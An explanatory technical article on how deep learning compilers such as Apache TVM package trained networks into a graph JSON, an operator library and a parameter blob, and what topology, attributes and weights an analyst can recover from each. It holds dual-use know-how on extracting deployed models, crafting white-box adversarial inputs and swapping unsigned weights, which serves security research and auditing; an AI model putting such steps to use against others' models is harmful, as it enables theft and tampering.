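# Compiled neural network deployment files: what the graph JSON, the operator library and the parameter file contain and reveal

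## From a trained network to files on a device

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, and training finds good values for them. Engineers train networks in software frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, usually on large machines, and then run the finished network elsewhere, such as in a phone app, on a server, or on a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory. A deep learning compiler, such as Apache TVM or Meta's Glow, turns the trained network into files for one particular kind of device. This is common in industry. *DnD*, by Wu, Kim and colleagues, gives the example of the chipmaker NXP, which builds a customised Glow into the development kit for its low-power microcontrollers.

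TVM's classic output consists of a JSON description of the network's graph, a library of machine code and a binary file of learned values. Someone who obtains these files can try to rebuild the network from them, and several research groups have written decompilers to do this. How much of the network can be recovered depends on what the compiler kept, reordered or discarded.

### A three-layer classifier

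One example is a small network that sorts colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. It has three layers with learned values and some simpler steps between them. Each step is an operator.

| Operator | Attributes | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | kernel 3×3, stride 1, padding 1 | 448 | 16 maps of 32×32 |
| ReLU | none | none | 16 maps of 32×32 |
| Convolution 2 | kernel 3×3, stride 2, padding 1 | 4,640 | 32 maps of 16×16 |
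| ReLU | none | none | 32 maps of 16×16 |
| Flatten | none | none | 8,192 numbers |
| Fully connected | 10 outputs | 81,930 | 10 scores |
| Softmax | none | none | 10 probabilities |

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. For output map c at position (y, x), with stride s and padding p:

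out[c, y, x] = b[c] + Σ W[c, i, u, v] · in[i, s·y + u − p, s·x + v − p]

The sum runs over the input channels i (red, green and blue in the first layer) and the kernel positions u and v. Training produces the weights W and biases b. The stride is the number of pixels the grid moves at each step, and the padding is the width of the border of zeros around the image. A fourth setting, dilation, spreads the kernel's sampling points apart. These settings are the operator's attributes, and a human designer usually fixes them before training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, a fully connected layer computes weighted sums of all its inputs, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

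The operators and the arrays of numbers (tensors) that pass between them form the computation graph. Its topology, meaning which operator feeds which, is a simple chain here. Larger networks often branch. For example, ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, has shortcuts that carry one operator's output past the next few operators and add it back in further on.

The example has 87,018 weights, or about 348 kilobytes at 32 bits each. Some of the attributes can be read from the weight arrays, but not all. The second convolution's weights form a 32×16×3×3 array, which shows that the kernel is 3×3. The array doesn't show the stride, because it would have the same shape with a stride of 1. The stride can be determined only from the size of the next tensor or from the code that steps through memory.

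### From graph to machine code

Compilation begins with import. Every framework has its own file format and operator definitions, and the compiler translates them into a common set of operators. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) describes how this stage identifies each operator and its settings, such as kernel size or pooling window, and checks that the tensor shapes are compatible. The result is an intermediate representation, a graph that specifies the computation but not how a processor should carry it out.

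The compiler then rewrites the graph. Constant folding works out in advance whatever depends only on fixed numbers. Suppose the developer had put batch normalisation after the first convolution, an operator that rescales each channel by y = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β. All four of its constants are fixed once training ends, so the compiler can merge them into the convolution:

W′ = (γ/σ)·W and b′ = (γ/σ)·(b − μ) + β

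The output is the same, but the graph has one fewer operator. W′ cannot be split back into the original W and γ/σ, because infinitely many pairs give the same product. Operators used only in training are also removed. In *TensorFlow Lite Micro*, David, Duke and colleagues (2020) say the export step should remove dropout, for example, which randomly switches off parts of a network while it learns.

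Operator fusion merges neighbours into one function, so that the processor need not write an intermediate result to memory and read it back. Chen, Moreau and colleagues (2018), in *TVM*, sort operators into four categories for this purpose:

- Injective operators, such as addition, map inputs to outputs one to one, and several of them can merge.
- Reductions, such as a sum, can absorb injective operators that feed them.
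- Complex-out-fusable operators, convolution among them, can absorb element-wise operators that follow.
- Opaque operators, such as sorting, stay alone.

In their tests on a graphics card, fusion made the workloads 1.2 to 2 times faster. These rules fuse each convolution in the example with the ReLU that follows it, reducing seven operators to five.

Compilers sometimes split one of the developer's operations into several before fusing them. In *te-comp*, a compiler for microcontrollers (Ngo, 2026), the import step breaks GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) into nine elementary operations, and a later pass fuses them back into one.

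A layout change alters the order of a tensor's numbers in memory. With channels first (NCHW), the red, green and blue values of the example's first pixel are at positions 0, 1,024 and 2,048. With channels last (NHWC), they are at 0, 1 and 2, so a processor that handles several adjacent numbers at once can process them together. *Leveraging Neural Graph Compilers in Machine Learning Research for Edge-Cloud Systems* (2025) notes that NVIDIA often recommends NHWC. TVM picks a preferred layout for each operator and inserts a conversion wherever adjacent operators use different layouts. Weights can change order as well. Reordering loses no values, but anyone who assumes the wrong order when rebuilding the network will get meaningless output.

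Next the compiler lowers each operator to loops. The convolution formula becomes a nest of loops, one for each index. In Ngo's sample kernel, the loops in the generated C code for a convolution count to 48, 48, 32, 3 and 3. These limits are literal numbers in the source because the compiler works from the exact shapes of one model. Optimisation can make the shapes harder to read from the loops. Chen and colleagues show a multiplication of two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices that starts as three loops. Tiling, which cuts the work into blocks that fit the hardware's fast memory, turns these into six loops, three that count to 128 and three that count to 8. An analyst then has to multiply 128 by 8 to recover the original limit of 1,024.

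Many compilers also quantise at around this point, storing each weight as a low-precision integer q that represents roughly scale × (q − zero point). With 8-bit integers, the example's weights would shrink from 348 to roughly 87 kilobytes. Recovering the approximate weights then requires the scales and zero points as well as the integers.

Finally, an ordinary compiler backend such as LLVM turns the loops into machine code. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that each operator or fused group typically becomes one function. This makes reverse engineering easier, since function boundaries roughly follow operator boundaries.

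### What has to be on the device

There are two basic ways to deploy the result, and they leave very different things on the device.

Interpreter-based deployment ships a data file that describes the network and a generic runtime with stock implementations of the operators. TensorFlow Lite Micro works this way on microcontrollers. The application gives the interpreter a model, a block of working memory and a table that matches operator types to functions. The interpreter then goes through the model's operators in order and calls the matching function for each. It passes the attributes as data, so the same convolution code works for every network.

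Interpretation adds little running time. David and colleagues measured an overhead below 0.1% on a person-detection model and 3 to 4% on a much smaller keyword detector, both on an Arm microcontroller. Memory is a bigger concern. Ngo, whose compiler competes with interpreters, puts their overhead at 20 to 50 kilobytes of working memory, which is a lot on a chip with 128 kilobytes. In return, a developer can update the model by replacing one file.

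Ahead-of-time compilation produces specialised code for each operator in a particular network. The example's two convolutions would become two different functions, because their strides and channel counts differ. This approach can eliminate the separate model entirely. Ngo's compiler emits C source in which the weights are constant arrays and the inference code calls no outside function, so the device needs only its firmware. To change the model, the developer has to replace the program.

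Interpreter-based programs are much easier to study because the accompanying data file already describes the model. Wu and colleagues left them out of their decompiler's scope for that reason. They add that without the data file, static analysis (studying code without running it) cannot extract the network from such a program, because the generic code contains nothing specific to that network.

Many systems fall between the two. TVM's graph executor calls specialised machine code, but a generic runtime still reads the order of the calls from the graph JSON. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes PyTorch's on-device system, which optimises the graph ahead of time and saves it as a list of instructions. Some instructions call stock operators, and others call blocks that a chip vendor's compiler has already translated for its accelerator. Google's TensorFlow Lite, now called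 LiteRT, still uses a single-file model format and an interpreter, but also offers optional ahead-of-time compilation for neural processing units (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026, *LiteRT*).

### Four kinds of information

A set of files can reveal four kinds of information about a network: its topology, operator types, operator attributes and weights. Wu and colleagues aim to recover all four. Liu and colleagues use the term "dimensions" for properties such as the number of channels in a convolution, which belong with the operator attributes.

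| Information | In the example | With an interpreter | In fully ahead-of-time code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | convolution 1 feeds ReLU, which feeds convolution 2 | the operator list in the model file | the order of calls and the memory that functions share |
| Operator types | convolution, ReLU, softmax | an entry for each operator | the arithmetic inside each function |
| Operator attributes | kernel 3×3, stride 2, padding 1 | fields stored with each operator | loop limits and address steps |
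| Weights | 87,018 numbers | arrays in the model file | constant arrays, perhaps reordered |

A partial leak can still be useful. Liu and colleagues point out that copying a network by sending it many inputs and training a substitute on its outputs generally requires prior knowledge of the architecture. The first three rows supply that knowledge. The weights alone are less useful because they are arrays with no instructions for combining them.

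Wu and colleagues separate the settings that shape the finished network from those that only control its training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the regularisation factor (a penalty on large weights). The training settings have no effect on the running network, and the binary does not contain them.

The developer's original graph can be only partly recovered. An analyst can separate a fused convolution and ReLU by recognising the arithmetic of each. A folded batch normalisation cannot be recovered, so the best anyone can rebuild is a network with a different graph that computes the same outputs. A fair test of recovery therefore compares behaviour as well as structure.

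### Who can open the files, and why it matters

The owner of a device is the most obvious person to extract its model. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that anyone with physical access or privileged software access can copy a complete model from storage. App users often need less access, because the model may be included in the app's package. The same review cites a 2024 study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models.

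Customers are a third group. Chen, Khanpour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reverse DNNs from AI Programs Automatically*, consider a developer who compiles a private network into a stand-alone program and sells it under licence, so the buyer legitimately holds every file needed to run it. Sometimes the files can be obtained without a device. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, took many of their models from firmware images that Apple distributes publicly. All these people have more access to the network than the user of an online service, who sees only its outputs.

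The most obvious harm is that a competitor with the architecture and weights can copy the network without paying to train it. Training can be expensive, and Chen, Khanpour and colleagues cite a cost above $400,000 for one network on rented Google hardware.

Recovered models also make it easier to fool the original. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a wrong answer. With white-box access, meaning knowledge of the architecture and weights, an attacker can calculate which way to nudge each pixel:

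x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L measures the network's error on the correct label, ∇ₓL is the direction in which changing the input raises that error fastest, and ε keeps the change small. Stronger methods repeat the step many times. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that such attacks succeeded 89.03% of the time with REOM, a tool that converts TensorFlow Lite models back into PyTorch, compared with 10.23% for a black-box method that sees only outputs. But another black-box study in the same review averaged 66.60% across ten real apps, so keeping the weights secret protects a model less than the first comparison suggests.

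It is less clear how much the files reveal about the training data. Membership inference is used to determine whether a particular record was in the training set, and model inversion is used to reconstruct training examples. The review has only indirect evidence that either attack works on files copied off a phone. Its membership result, up to 92% accuracy, comes from a server that takes part in collaborative training, and its inversion result starts from a network's intermediate outputs. The concern is still reasonable, because weights can retain details of the training data.

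The same recovery also has legitimate uses. Agyemang and colleagues ran Apple's text-message filters directly and found that they labelled eight or nine of ten hand-written phishing messages as "transactional". The sample was small, and the test covered only the filter's label, not where a phone would put the message, but it showed that an outsider could check the model without Apple's help. Wu and colleagues list patching, hardening and detecting hidden backdoors among the uses of a decompiled network. Liu and colleagues used recovery for migration, moving networks from Intel programs onto graphics processors, which the compiled originals could not use.

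## TVM's three files, opened one by one

TVM's graph executor, the part of the runtime that calls a network's compiled functions in order, needs three files. Apache TVM's *Deploy NNVM Modules* lists them as the graph JSON, the library of compiled functions and the parameter blob, and its sample code names them deploy.json, deploy.so and deploy.params. (NNVM was TVM's graph format before Relay.) The device also needs the runtime itself, which takes up 300 to 600 kilobytes according to TVM's *How to Deploy Compiled Modules*. The runtime is the same for every network, so the three files contain everything specific to one network.

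A small network is enough to show what each file contains. Its input is one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 1×3×224×224 numbers. A 7×7 convolution with stride 2 and padding 3 turns the image into 64 maps of 112×112, and a ReLU follows. A 3×3 max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, then shrinks the maps to 56×56. Many ResNets begin this way, but with batch normalisation after the convolution. TVM fuses the ReLU into the convolution, so the library has two functions.

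### The graph JSON

For this network, TVM would write a file close to the following invented one:

```
{ "nodes": [
    { "op": "null", "name": "data", "inputs": [] },
    { "op": "null", "name": "p0", "inputs": [] },
    { "op": "tvm_op",
      "name": "tvmgen_default_fused_nn_conv2d_nn_relu",
      "attrs": {
        "func_name": "tvmgen_default_fused_nn_conv2d_nn_relu",
        "num_inputs": "2", "num_outputs": "1", "flatten_data": "0",
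        "data_layout": "NCHW", "kernel_layout": "OIHW",
        "out_layout": "", "hash": "5c1d09e27ab3f846" },
      "inputs": [ [0, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0] ] },
    { "op": "tvm_op",
      "name": "tvmgen_default_fused_nn_max_pool2d",
      "attrs": {
        "func_name": "tvmgen_default_fused_nn_max_pool2d",
        "num_inputs": "1", "num_outputs": "1", "flatten_data": "0",
        "layout": "NCHW", "out_layout": "",
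        "hash": "e80b6f3172d4c95a" },
      "inputs": [ [2, 0, 0] ] } ],
  "arg_nodes": [0, 1],
  "heads": [ [3, 0, 0] ],
  "attrs": {
    "shape": [ "list_shape",
      [ [1, 3, 224, 224], [64, 3, 7, 7],
        [1, 64, 112, 112], [1, 64, 56, 56] ] ],
    "dltype": [ "list_str",
      ["float32", "float32", "float32", "float32"] ],
    "storage_id": [ "list_int", [0, 1, 2, 3] ],
    "device_index": [ "list_int", [1, 1, 1, 1] ] },
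  "node_row_ptr": [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] }
```

The Apache TVM test suite contains a real file with the same structure for a single addition. In *Reading Input/output tensor shapes from SO and other metadata*, a thread on TVM's forum, a developer reports finding no formal specification for the JSON. The closest substitute is the source code that writes it, Apache TVM's *Graph executor codegen*.

The graph JSON is a list of nodes followed by tables about them. A node with the op "null" is a placeholder for either an input to the network or an array of weights, and a node with the op "tvm_op" is a call to a compiled function. Numbering starts at 0, so the convolution is node 2 and the pooling is node 3.

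The "inputs" field gives the topology. Each entry has three numbers: the node that produces the tensor, which of that node's outputs to use, and a version number that the code generator always sets to 0. The pooling node's entry is 2, 0, 0, meaning the first output of node 2, the convolution. In a ResNet, a node that adds a shortcut back in lists two earlier nodes. The "heads" field lists the network's outputs in the same form, and "arg_nodes" lists the placeholders. An analyst can tell the image from the weights because only the weights' names also appear in the parameter blob.

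This topology is the same on every run. The code generator stops with an error if the network contains an if-statement, and it requires every tensor dimension to be a fixed number.

The function names list the operator types, even where fusion has combined several operators into one function. "nn_conv2d_nn_relu" is a convolution followed by a ReLU, and "default" is the module name that TVM uses if the developer doesn't choose another. Another forum thread, *Computation graph after relay build*, includes the whole JSON of a real network with four convolutions. Three of its functions have names ending in "fused_nn_conv2d_expand_dims_add_nn_relu", with a number added to the second and third. Each performs a convolution, reshapes the bias array, adds the bias and applies a ReLU. The fourth convolution has no ReLU.

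The names and shapes together can reveal a network's purpose. The forum network takes a single-channel 224×224 image, and its last convolution produces nine maps of the same size. A function named "reshape_transpose_reshape" then rearranges the nine maps into one 672×672 image. This is three times as wide and three times as high as the input, so the network almost certainly enlarges greyscale images.

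A reshape operator can appear in the JSON without any compiled code. The three-layer classifier, for example, flattens 32 maps of 16×16 into 8,192 numbers, which changes their shape but not their order in memory. If the input and output share the same memory, the code generator writes a node called "reshape_nop" with the function name "__nop", and the runtime skips it.

The developer's names for the weights usually disappear because the code generator renames constants p0, p1 and so on, in the order it reaches them. Arrays that remain ordinary inputs keep their earlier names, which seems to be why the placeholders in the forum network are named 1 to 9.

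The tables after the nodes have one entry for each tensor. "shape" and "dltype" give its dimensions and data type. 8-bit weights would have the type int8, as in the sample convolution in *解读 GraphExecutorCodegen*, a Chinese-language tutorial on the code generator. The format has no field for the weights' scales and zero points. "device_index" identifies the kind of processor, where 1 is an ordinary CPU. "node_row_ptr" gives the position of each node's first tensor in the tables. It matters only when a node has several outputs, which shifts the entries for all later nodes.

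"storage_id" assigns each tensor a slot in memory, and tensors that the network doesn't need at the same time can share one. In the forum network, the five function outputs use slots 9, 10, 9, 10 and 9. They would take about 35.7 megabytes in separate slots, at 32 bits per number. Apache TVM's *tvm-graph-rt 0.1.0-alpha*, a Rust version of the runtime, makes each slot as large as its largest tensor, so two slots of 12.8 megabytes are enough. Operators that use the same slot aren't necessarily connected, so an analyst who links operators by memory address without the JSON has to check which function last wrote to each address.

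### Attributes missing from the JSON

The JSON leaves out most of the convolution's settings. The Apache TVM header file that defines a convolution before compilation has fields for strides and groups (sets of channels that the convolution processes separately), among others. Two compiler steps filter these fields. In the Apache TVM source, a pass called LabelOps copies a setting to the fused function only if the setting's name contains "layout", which excludes stride, padding and dilation. The graph code generator then copies only the remaining settings whose values are text.

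According to a comment in LabelOps, the layouts and the hash are there for the profiler, which measures running time. The hash is computed from the fused function's structure, so changing the dilation should change the hash. In principle, someone with the same version of TVM could compile several candidate layers and see which one gives the same hash, but only if the rest of the fused function matched as well.

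The older NNVM format looks similar to the graph executor's JSON but is much more revealing. Apache TVM's *NNVM Graph JSON Specification* shows a convolution node with the operator type "conv2d" and lists its settings as readable text: 64 channels, a 3×3 kernel, padding of 1, strides of 1, dilation of 1, one group and a bias. The format has to include these settings because it describes a graph for other software to compile or run. The graph executor's JSON doesn't need them because they are already part of the machine code.

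A reader can infer some of the missing settings from tensor shapes. The weight array in the example is 64×3×7×7 in OIHW layout (output channels, input channels, height, width), so the kernel is 7×7. Each filter covers all three input channels, which means there is only one group.

The remaining settings have to fit the sizes of the input and output. For an input of height H, a kernel of height k, stride s, dilation d and P rows of padding in total, the output height is:

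floor((H + P − d·(k − 1) − 1) / s) + 1

The width follows the same rule. Several combinations turn 224 into 112:

| Stride | Dilation | Rows of padding above and below | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 and 3 | floor(223 / 2) + 1 = 112 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 and 6 | floor(223 / 2) + 1 = 112 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 and 3 | floor(222 / 2) + 1 = 112 |
| 1 | 19 | 1 and 1 | floor(111 / 1) + 1 = 112 |

Some of these designs are unlikely. With dilation 19, neighbouring kernel weights would apply to pixels 19 apart. The layer with stride 2 and dilation 2 is valid, but it would read only even-numbered rows and columns and ignore three quarters of the image.

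The padding, 2 on one side and 3 on the other, is a more realistic source of error. TensorFlow's "same" padding rule produces it for this layer, whereas the usual PyTorch ResNet has 3 on each side. An analyst who chose wrongly would get a layer with the right shapes and weights, but its filters would be applied to the image one pixel off.

Pooling is harder because it has no weights, so no array shows the size of its window. The JSON fits both a 3×3 window with stride 2 and padding 1 and a 2×2 window with stride 2 and no padding, since each reduces 112 to 56.

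### The operator library

The operator library, deploy.so, is a standard shared library, a file that programs load while running. Its functions have the same names as in the JSON. The Apache TVM documentation describes "func_name" as corresponding to a symbol in the library. The runtime finds functions by these names, so ordinary stripping, which removes debugging information and internal names, must keep them.

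Identical layers can share a function. When the code generator reaches a function name it has already used, it adds a number to the node's name but doesn't change the function name. Someone who has only the library may therefore count fewer layers than the network has.

All the functions have the same interface, which TVM calls the packed function API. According to its Apache TVM source, each function takes six parameters:

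- a pointer to the list of arguments
- a pointer to their type codes
- the number of arguments
- a place for a return value
- a place for the return value's type
- a resource handle

The argument list holds the tensors, with the inputs first and the outputs last. For the convolution, these are the image, the weights and the output. Each argument is a pointer to a small record with the address of the data, the device, the number of dimensions, the data type and the shape.

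Each function starts by checking these records. It first checks that it has received the right number of arguments, which is 3 for the convolution. The Apache TVM source that generates the remaining checks compares each tensor's number of dimensions, data type, shape, memory spacing and device with the values from compilation. The convolution's machine code therefore contains these tests:

| Argument | Dimensions | Type | Shape |
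|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 4 | float32 | 1, 3, 224, 224 |
| Weights | 4 | float32 | 64, 3, 7, 7 |
| Output | 4 | float32 | 1, 64, 112, 112 |

These checks are meant to stop a program from passing a tensor of the wrong size, which could make the function read or overwrite unrelated memory. They also let an analyst get the shapes from the library without the JSON. The error message for a wrong number of arguments begins with the function's name, so the list of fused operators can appear in the library's text as well as in its table of names.

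*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a decompiler for compiled networks, gives an example from a function with two parameters. The first comparison checks that the argument count is 2. Three more check the first parameter's data type: code 2 for floating point, 32 bits, and one value per element. The next five check its shape, which is 1, 1c, 1c, 1c and 4 in hexadecimal, or 1×28×28×28×4 in decimal. The second parameter's shape, read the same way, is 1×112×28×28. The positions in the shape list increase by 8 bytes because TVM stores each dimension as a 64-bit integer.

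This function converts the layout. Its input has 28 blocks of 4 channels, and its output has the same 112 channels in ordinary order. Li and colleagues read the shapes automatically by scanning the disassembled code, and report that the checks appear in both old and recent versions of TVM.

The arithmetic after the checks reveals the stride, padding and dilation of the 7×7 convolution. The checks alone don't, because every combination that fits the JSON's shapes also passes them. With stride 2 and padding 3, the function multiplies weight W[c, i, u, v] by the pixel at row 2y + u − 3 and column 2x + v − 3. With the same stride but dilation 2 and padding 6, the pixel is at row 2y + 2u − 6 and column 2x + 2v − 6, so the function reads from different memory offsets.

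Suppose the function first copies the image into a larger buffer that includes the border of zeros. Each number takes 4 bytes, and the buffer stores each channel row by row:

| Candidate | Width of buffer | Step to next weight in a row | Step to next kernel row | Step to next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilation 1, padding 3 and 3 | 230 | 4 bytes | 920 bytes | 8 bytes |
| Dilation 1, padding 2 and 3 | 229 | 4 bytes | 916 bytes | 8 bytes |
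| Dilation 2, padding 6 and 6 | 236 | 8 bytes | 1,888 bytes | 8 bytes |

The step to the next output is 8 bytes in every row because the stride is 2, so only the other columns distinguish the candidates. In tiled loops, an analyst may have to piece these distances together from several instructions, but the function must still read the right pixels to compute the right answer.

An analyst can also tell the candidates apart by running the function on a blank image, then changing one pixel in an odd-numbered row (counting from 0) and running it again. If the layer has stride 2, dilation 2 and padding 6, no output changes. With the other two candidates, some outputs normally change, although the ReLU can hide a change when the result is negative. The same method works for the pooling operator, whose window size appears in neither the JSON nor the weights.

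The library alone contains little information about topology, because the runtime calls each compiled function in turn and the functions don't call one another. Matching output shapes to input shapes is enough to order the forum network's five functions, since only one sequence fits. This method fails for a deep ResNet, where many layers have inputs and outputs of the same size.

### The parameter blob

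The third file contains the weights as a list of named arrays. Its structure is simple enough to work out the position of every byte. The example has a single weight array, p0, with 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 numbers. At 4 bytes each they take 37,632 bytes. The Apache TVM source for saving parameters writes the header and the names, and Apache TVM's *ndarray.h* contains the code that writes each array:

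| Starts at byte | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | marker for a TVM parameter file, F7E58D4F05049CB7 |
| 8 | 8 | reserved, zero |
| 16 | 8 | number of names: 1 |
| 24 | 8 | length of the first name: 2 |
| 32 | 2 | the name, p0 |
| 34 | 8 | number of arrays: 1 |
| 42 | 8 | marker for an array, DD5E40F096B4A13F |
| 50 | 8 | reserved, zero |
| 58 | 8 | device: CPU, number 0 |
| 66 | 4 | number of dimensions: 4 |
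| 70 | 4 | data type: floating point, 32 bits, one value per element |
| 74 | 32 | shape: 64, 3, 7, 7 |
| 106 | 8 | size of the data: 37,632 |
| 114 | 37,632 | the weights |

The file is 37,746 bytes long, and all but 114 of them are weights. Numbers are stored in little-endian order, with the lowest byte first, so the markers appear backwards in a program that displays raw bytes. In a file with more arrays, all the names come first and the arrays follow in the same order.

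TVM saves every array as a CPU array, even if the network will run on a graphics card, so that a machine without one can still load the file. The loader checks the markers and confirms that each array's size agrees with its shape. The format has no compression, encryption or signature, so anyone who knows the layout can read the weights, or replace them with others of the same shape, without changing the library. The current Apache TVM code still has a function for saving parameters this way, and the documentation still has the code that writes and reads the arrays.

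The parameter file doesn't record what each array is for, but an array with four dimensions probably belongs to a convolution, and one with two to a fully connected layer. ReLU, pooling and softmax have no weights, so they don't appear in it. The graph JSON links each array to its operator. The convolution node, for example, lists p0 as its second input.

TVM saves the weights after constant folding, so the numbers may already include the constants of a batch normalisation.

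Layout changes alter the order of the numbers instead. Li and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the compiler groups the output channels into blocks of A and the input channels into blocks of B, so a kernel of shape O×I×K×K becomes (O/A)×(I/B)×K×K×B×A. With A = 8 and B = 3, the example's array becomes 8×1×7×7×3×8. It still has 9,408 numbers, but the file is 16 bytes longer because it lists two more dimensions.

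In the original layout, the first seven numbers are the top row of one filter's red-channel kernel, while in the blocked layout the first eight are the top-left red weights of eight different filters. The first weight of the second filter moves from position 147 to position 1, counting from 0.

The change is easy to reverse, because the files show it in several places. The blob lists six dimensions instead of four, and the JSON's kernel layout becomes OIHW3i8o, meaning blocks of three input and eight output channels. The shape checks in the library also have six dimensions. With this information, an analyst can put every weight back:

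W[8·O + a, 3·I + b, u, v] = B[O, I, u, v, b, a]

B is the blocked array, O and I are the block numbers, and a and b are positions within a block. The tensors between layers can also have blocked layouts, in which case the JSON's shape table would list the convolution's output as 1×8×112×112×8 instead of 1×64×112×112. TVM inserts functions that convert between layouts, like the one that Li and colleagues print. These functions were not in the developer's network, so someone rebuilding it can leave them out after restoring the ordinary layout.

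### Loading and running the network

The sample code in *Deploy NNVM Modules* loads the three files in both Python and C++. Apart from the order of steps 3 and 4, which the application can swap, the sequence is the same for every network:

1. **Load the library.** The application opens deploy.so through the operating system's standard loader. *TVM LoadFromFile函数分析*, a Chinese-language walk through the source code, explains that TVM also looks for a block of packed data inside the library, which can hold code for a graphics card or another accelerator. If there is none, TVM treats the file as a plain library of functions.

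2. **Create the executor from the JSON.** The application passes in the text of deploy.json, the library and the choice of device. The runtime allocates the memory slots, which take 602,112 bytes for the image, 37,632 for the weights, 3,211,264 for the convolution's output and 802,816 for the pooled output. It then goes through the nodes in order, skips the placeholders, finds each compiled function by name and attaches the right tensors to it.

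3. **Load the parameters.** The runtime reads deploy.params and copies each array to the placeholder with the same name. The array p0 goes to node 1. The Rust version prints a warning if the file contains a name that isn't in the graph.

4. **Set the input.** The application copies an image to the placeholder called "data". The C++ sample reads 3 × 224 × 224 × 4 bytes from a file named cat.bin.

5. **Run.** The runtime calls the functions one after another, here the convolution with its ReLU and then the pooling. The application reads the result from the output listed under "heads".

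The header file for Apache TVM's C runtime for microcontrollers has the same sequence of calls. Version 0.18 still uses this arrangement and includes a sample program that sets up the graph runtime from a folder of compiled files.

Most of the work happens in step 2, and the last step involves no decisions. Every call goes through the same interface, with records that give the address and shape of every tensor, so a person who controls the device can study the network by watching each function's inputs and outputs during a single run. An encrypted JSON or parameter blob would still have to be decrypted before steps 2 and 3, because the runtime needs the JSON as plain text and the parameters as plain arrays.

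### What each file reveals

Each file leaves something out, but together the three cover nearly everything except what the compiler discarded. Information is "explicit" if the file contains it in readable form and "inferable" if an analyst can work it out from shapes or machine code. TVM can also pack the pieces into a single file without changing their contents.

| Component | Topology | Operator types | Operator attributes | Weights |
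|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph JSON | Explicit, in each node's inputs | Explicit, in the function names | Layouts explicit; kernel size, channels and groups inferable for convolutions; stride, padding, dilation and pooling window only narrowed down | Absent, apart from shapes and data types |
| Operator library | Mostly absent; inferable from matching shapes in simple networks | Explicit while the names remain; otherwise inferable from the arithmetic | Inferable from the shape checks, loop limits and memory steps | Absent, apart from shapes and data types |
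| Parameter blob | Absent | Partly inferable from array shapes; absent for operators without weights | Kernel size and channels inferable; stride, padding and dilation absent | Explicit, though perhaps reordered, quantised or merged with other constants |

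## One library, an archive or bytecode: other ways TVM packages a model

TVM can write the graph JSON, the operator library and the parameter blob as separate files or put all three into one shared library. For microcontrollers, it can write an archive with a file for each piece of compiler output. Since version 0.20, released in 2025, TVM has compiled models into a newer form that uses bytecode instead of the JSON, so a script written to read the JSON may not work.

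### One library with the JSON inside

If a developer exports the whole compiled model in one step, TVM writes a single library, which the tests in the Apache TVM source code name deploy_lib.so. It contains the same kind of machine code as deploy.so, plus a block of packed data that holds the JSON and the weights. The runtime looks for this block whenever it opens a library.

This makes the application shorter. It loads the library and calls a function named "default", which creates an executor with the graph and weights already in place. Then it sets the input and runs the network.

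Anyone who can load the library can also extract the JSON. One test exports a small synthetic network, reloads it and calls get_graph_json. The test passes only if the result is a string containing "tvmgen_default_fused_nn_softmax_add", the name of a function that combines a softmax with an addition.

Another function, get_graph_params, returns the weights. Its test compiles a single 3×3 convolution with three input and three output channels, then checks that the 81 weights in p0 match the originals to within about 0.00001. The test can't detect weights in the wrong order, because it gives every weight the same value. It also deletes any dimensions of size 1 before comparing, probably because the compiler groups the weights into blocks of three input and three output channels, which changes the kernel's shape from 3×3×3×3 to 1×1×3×3×3×3. So get_graph_params probably returns the weights in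 the compiler's order, and an analyst still has to undo the blocking.

Both calls need a compatible processor and a runtime that includes the graph executor. Without the executor, the runtime stops with an error about a missing loader for GraphExecutorFactory, TVM's name for this kind of package. But TVM doesn't encrypt the packed data, so a tool that lists readable text in a binary file should show the JSON without running anything.

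Developers can call remove_params to produce a copy of the compiled model without the weights. The tests save the weights separately as deploy_param.params, which the application then has to load before it runs the network. Someone who has only the library can still read the topology, the operator types and the shape of every weight array from the JSON, but not the learned values.

### The archive for microcontrollers

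Many microcontrollers have no operating system that could load a shared library. For these devices, Apache TVM's *Model Library Format* describes a tar archive that a developer's build tools can unpack and compile into firmware. For a model named "example", the archive would contain these files:

| File | Content |
|---|---|
| codegen/host/src/lib0.c | the operator functions as C source code |
| codegen/host/src/lib1.c | metadata for TVM's C runtime |
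| executor-config/graph/graph.json | the graph JSON |
| parameters/example.params | the parameter blob |
| src/relay.txt | the network as a readable program |
| metadata.json | the model's name, export time, target and memory use |

If the developer compiles through LLVM instead of generating C, a lib directory with machine-code files replaces the C sources.

The graph JSON and parameter blob have the same formats as in the classic output, so the same scripts can read them. The most revealing file is relay.txt. Relay was TVM's language for describing a network as a graph of operators, and the compiler used it as its input. For the network with a 7×7 convolution, a ReLU and a max pooling, the text would look much like this invented example:

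```
fn (%data: Tensor[(1, 3, 224, 224), float32],
    %weight: Tensor[(64, 3, 7, 7), float32]) {
  %0 = nn.conv2d(%data, %weight, strides=[2, 2],
         padding=[3, 3, 3, 3], channels=64, kernel_size=[7, 7]);
  %1 = nn.relu(%0);
  nn.max_pool2d(%1, pool_size=[3, 3], strides=[2, 2],
         padding=[1, 1, 1, 1])
}
```

The graph JSON leaves out the stride, padding and pooling window, but they appear here in plain text. Relay doesn't print settings left at their defaults, so the dilation, which isn't shown, is 1.

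According to the documentation, the src directory holds source code that TVM consumes, so the text should show the network before fusion and constant folding. A batch normalisation after the convolution would still have its own line here, even though the compiled code had merged the two. The parameter file contains what TVM calls simplified parameters, so an analyst would learn that the batch normalisation existed but not its original constants.

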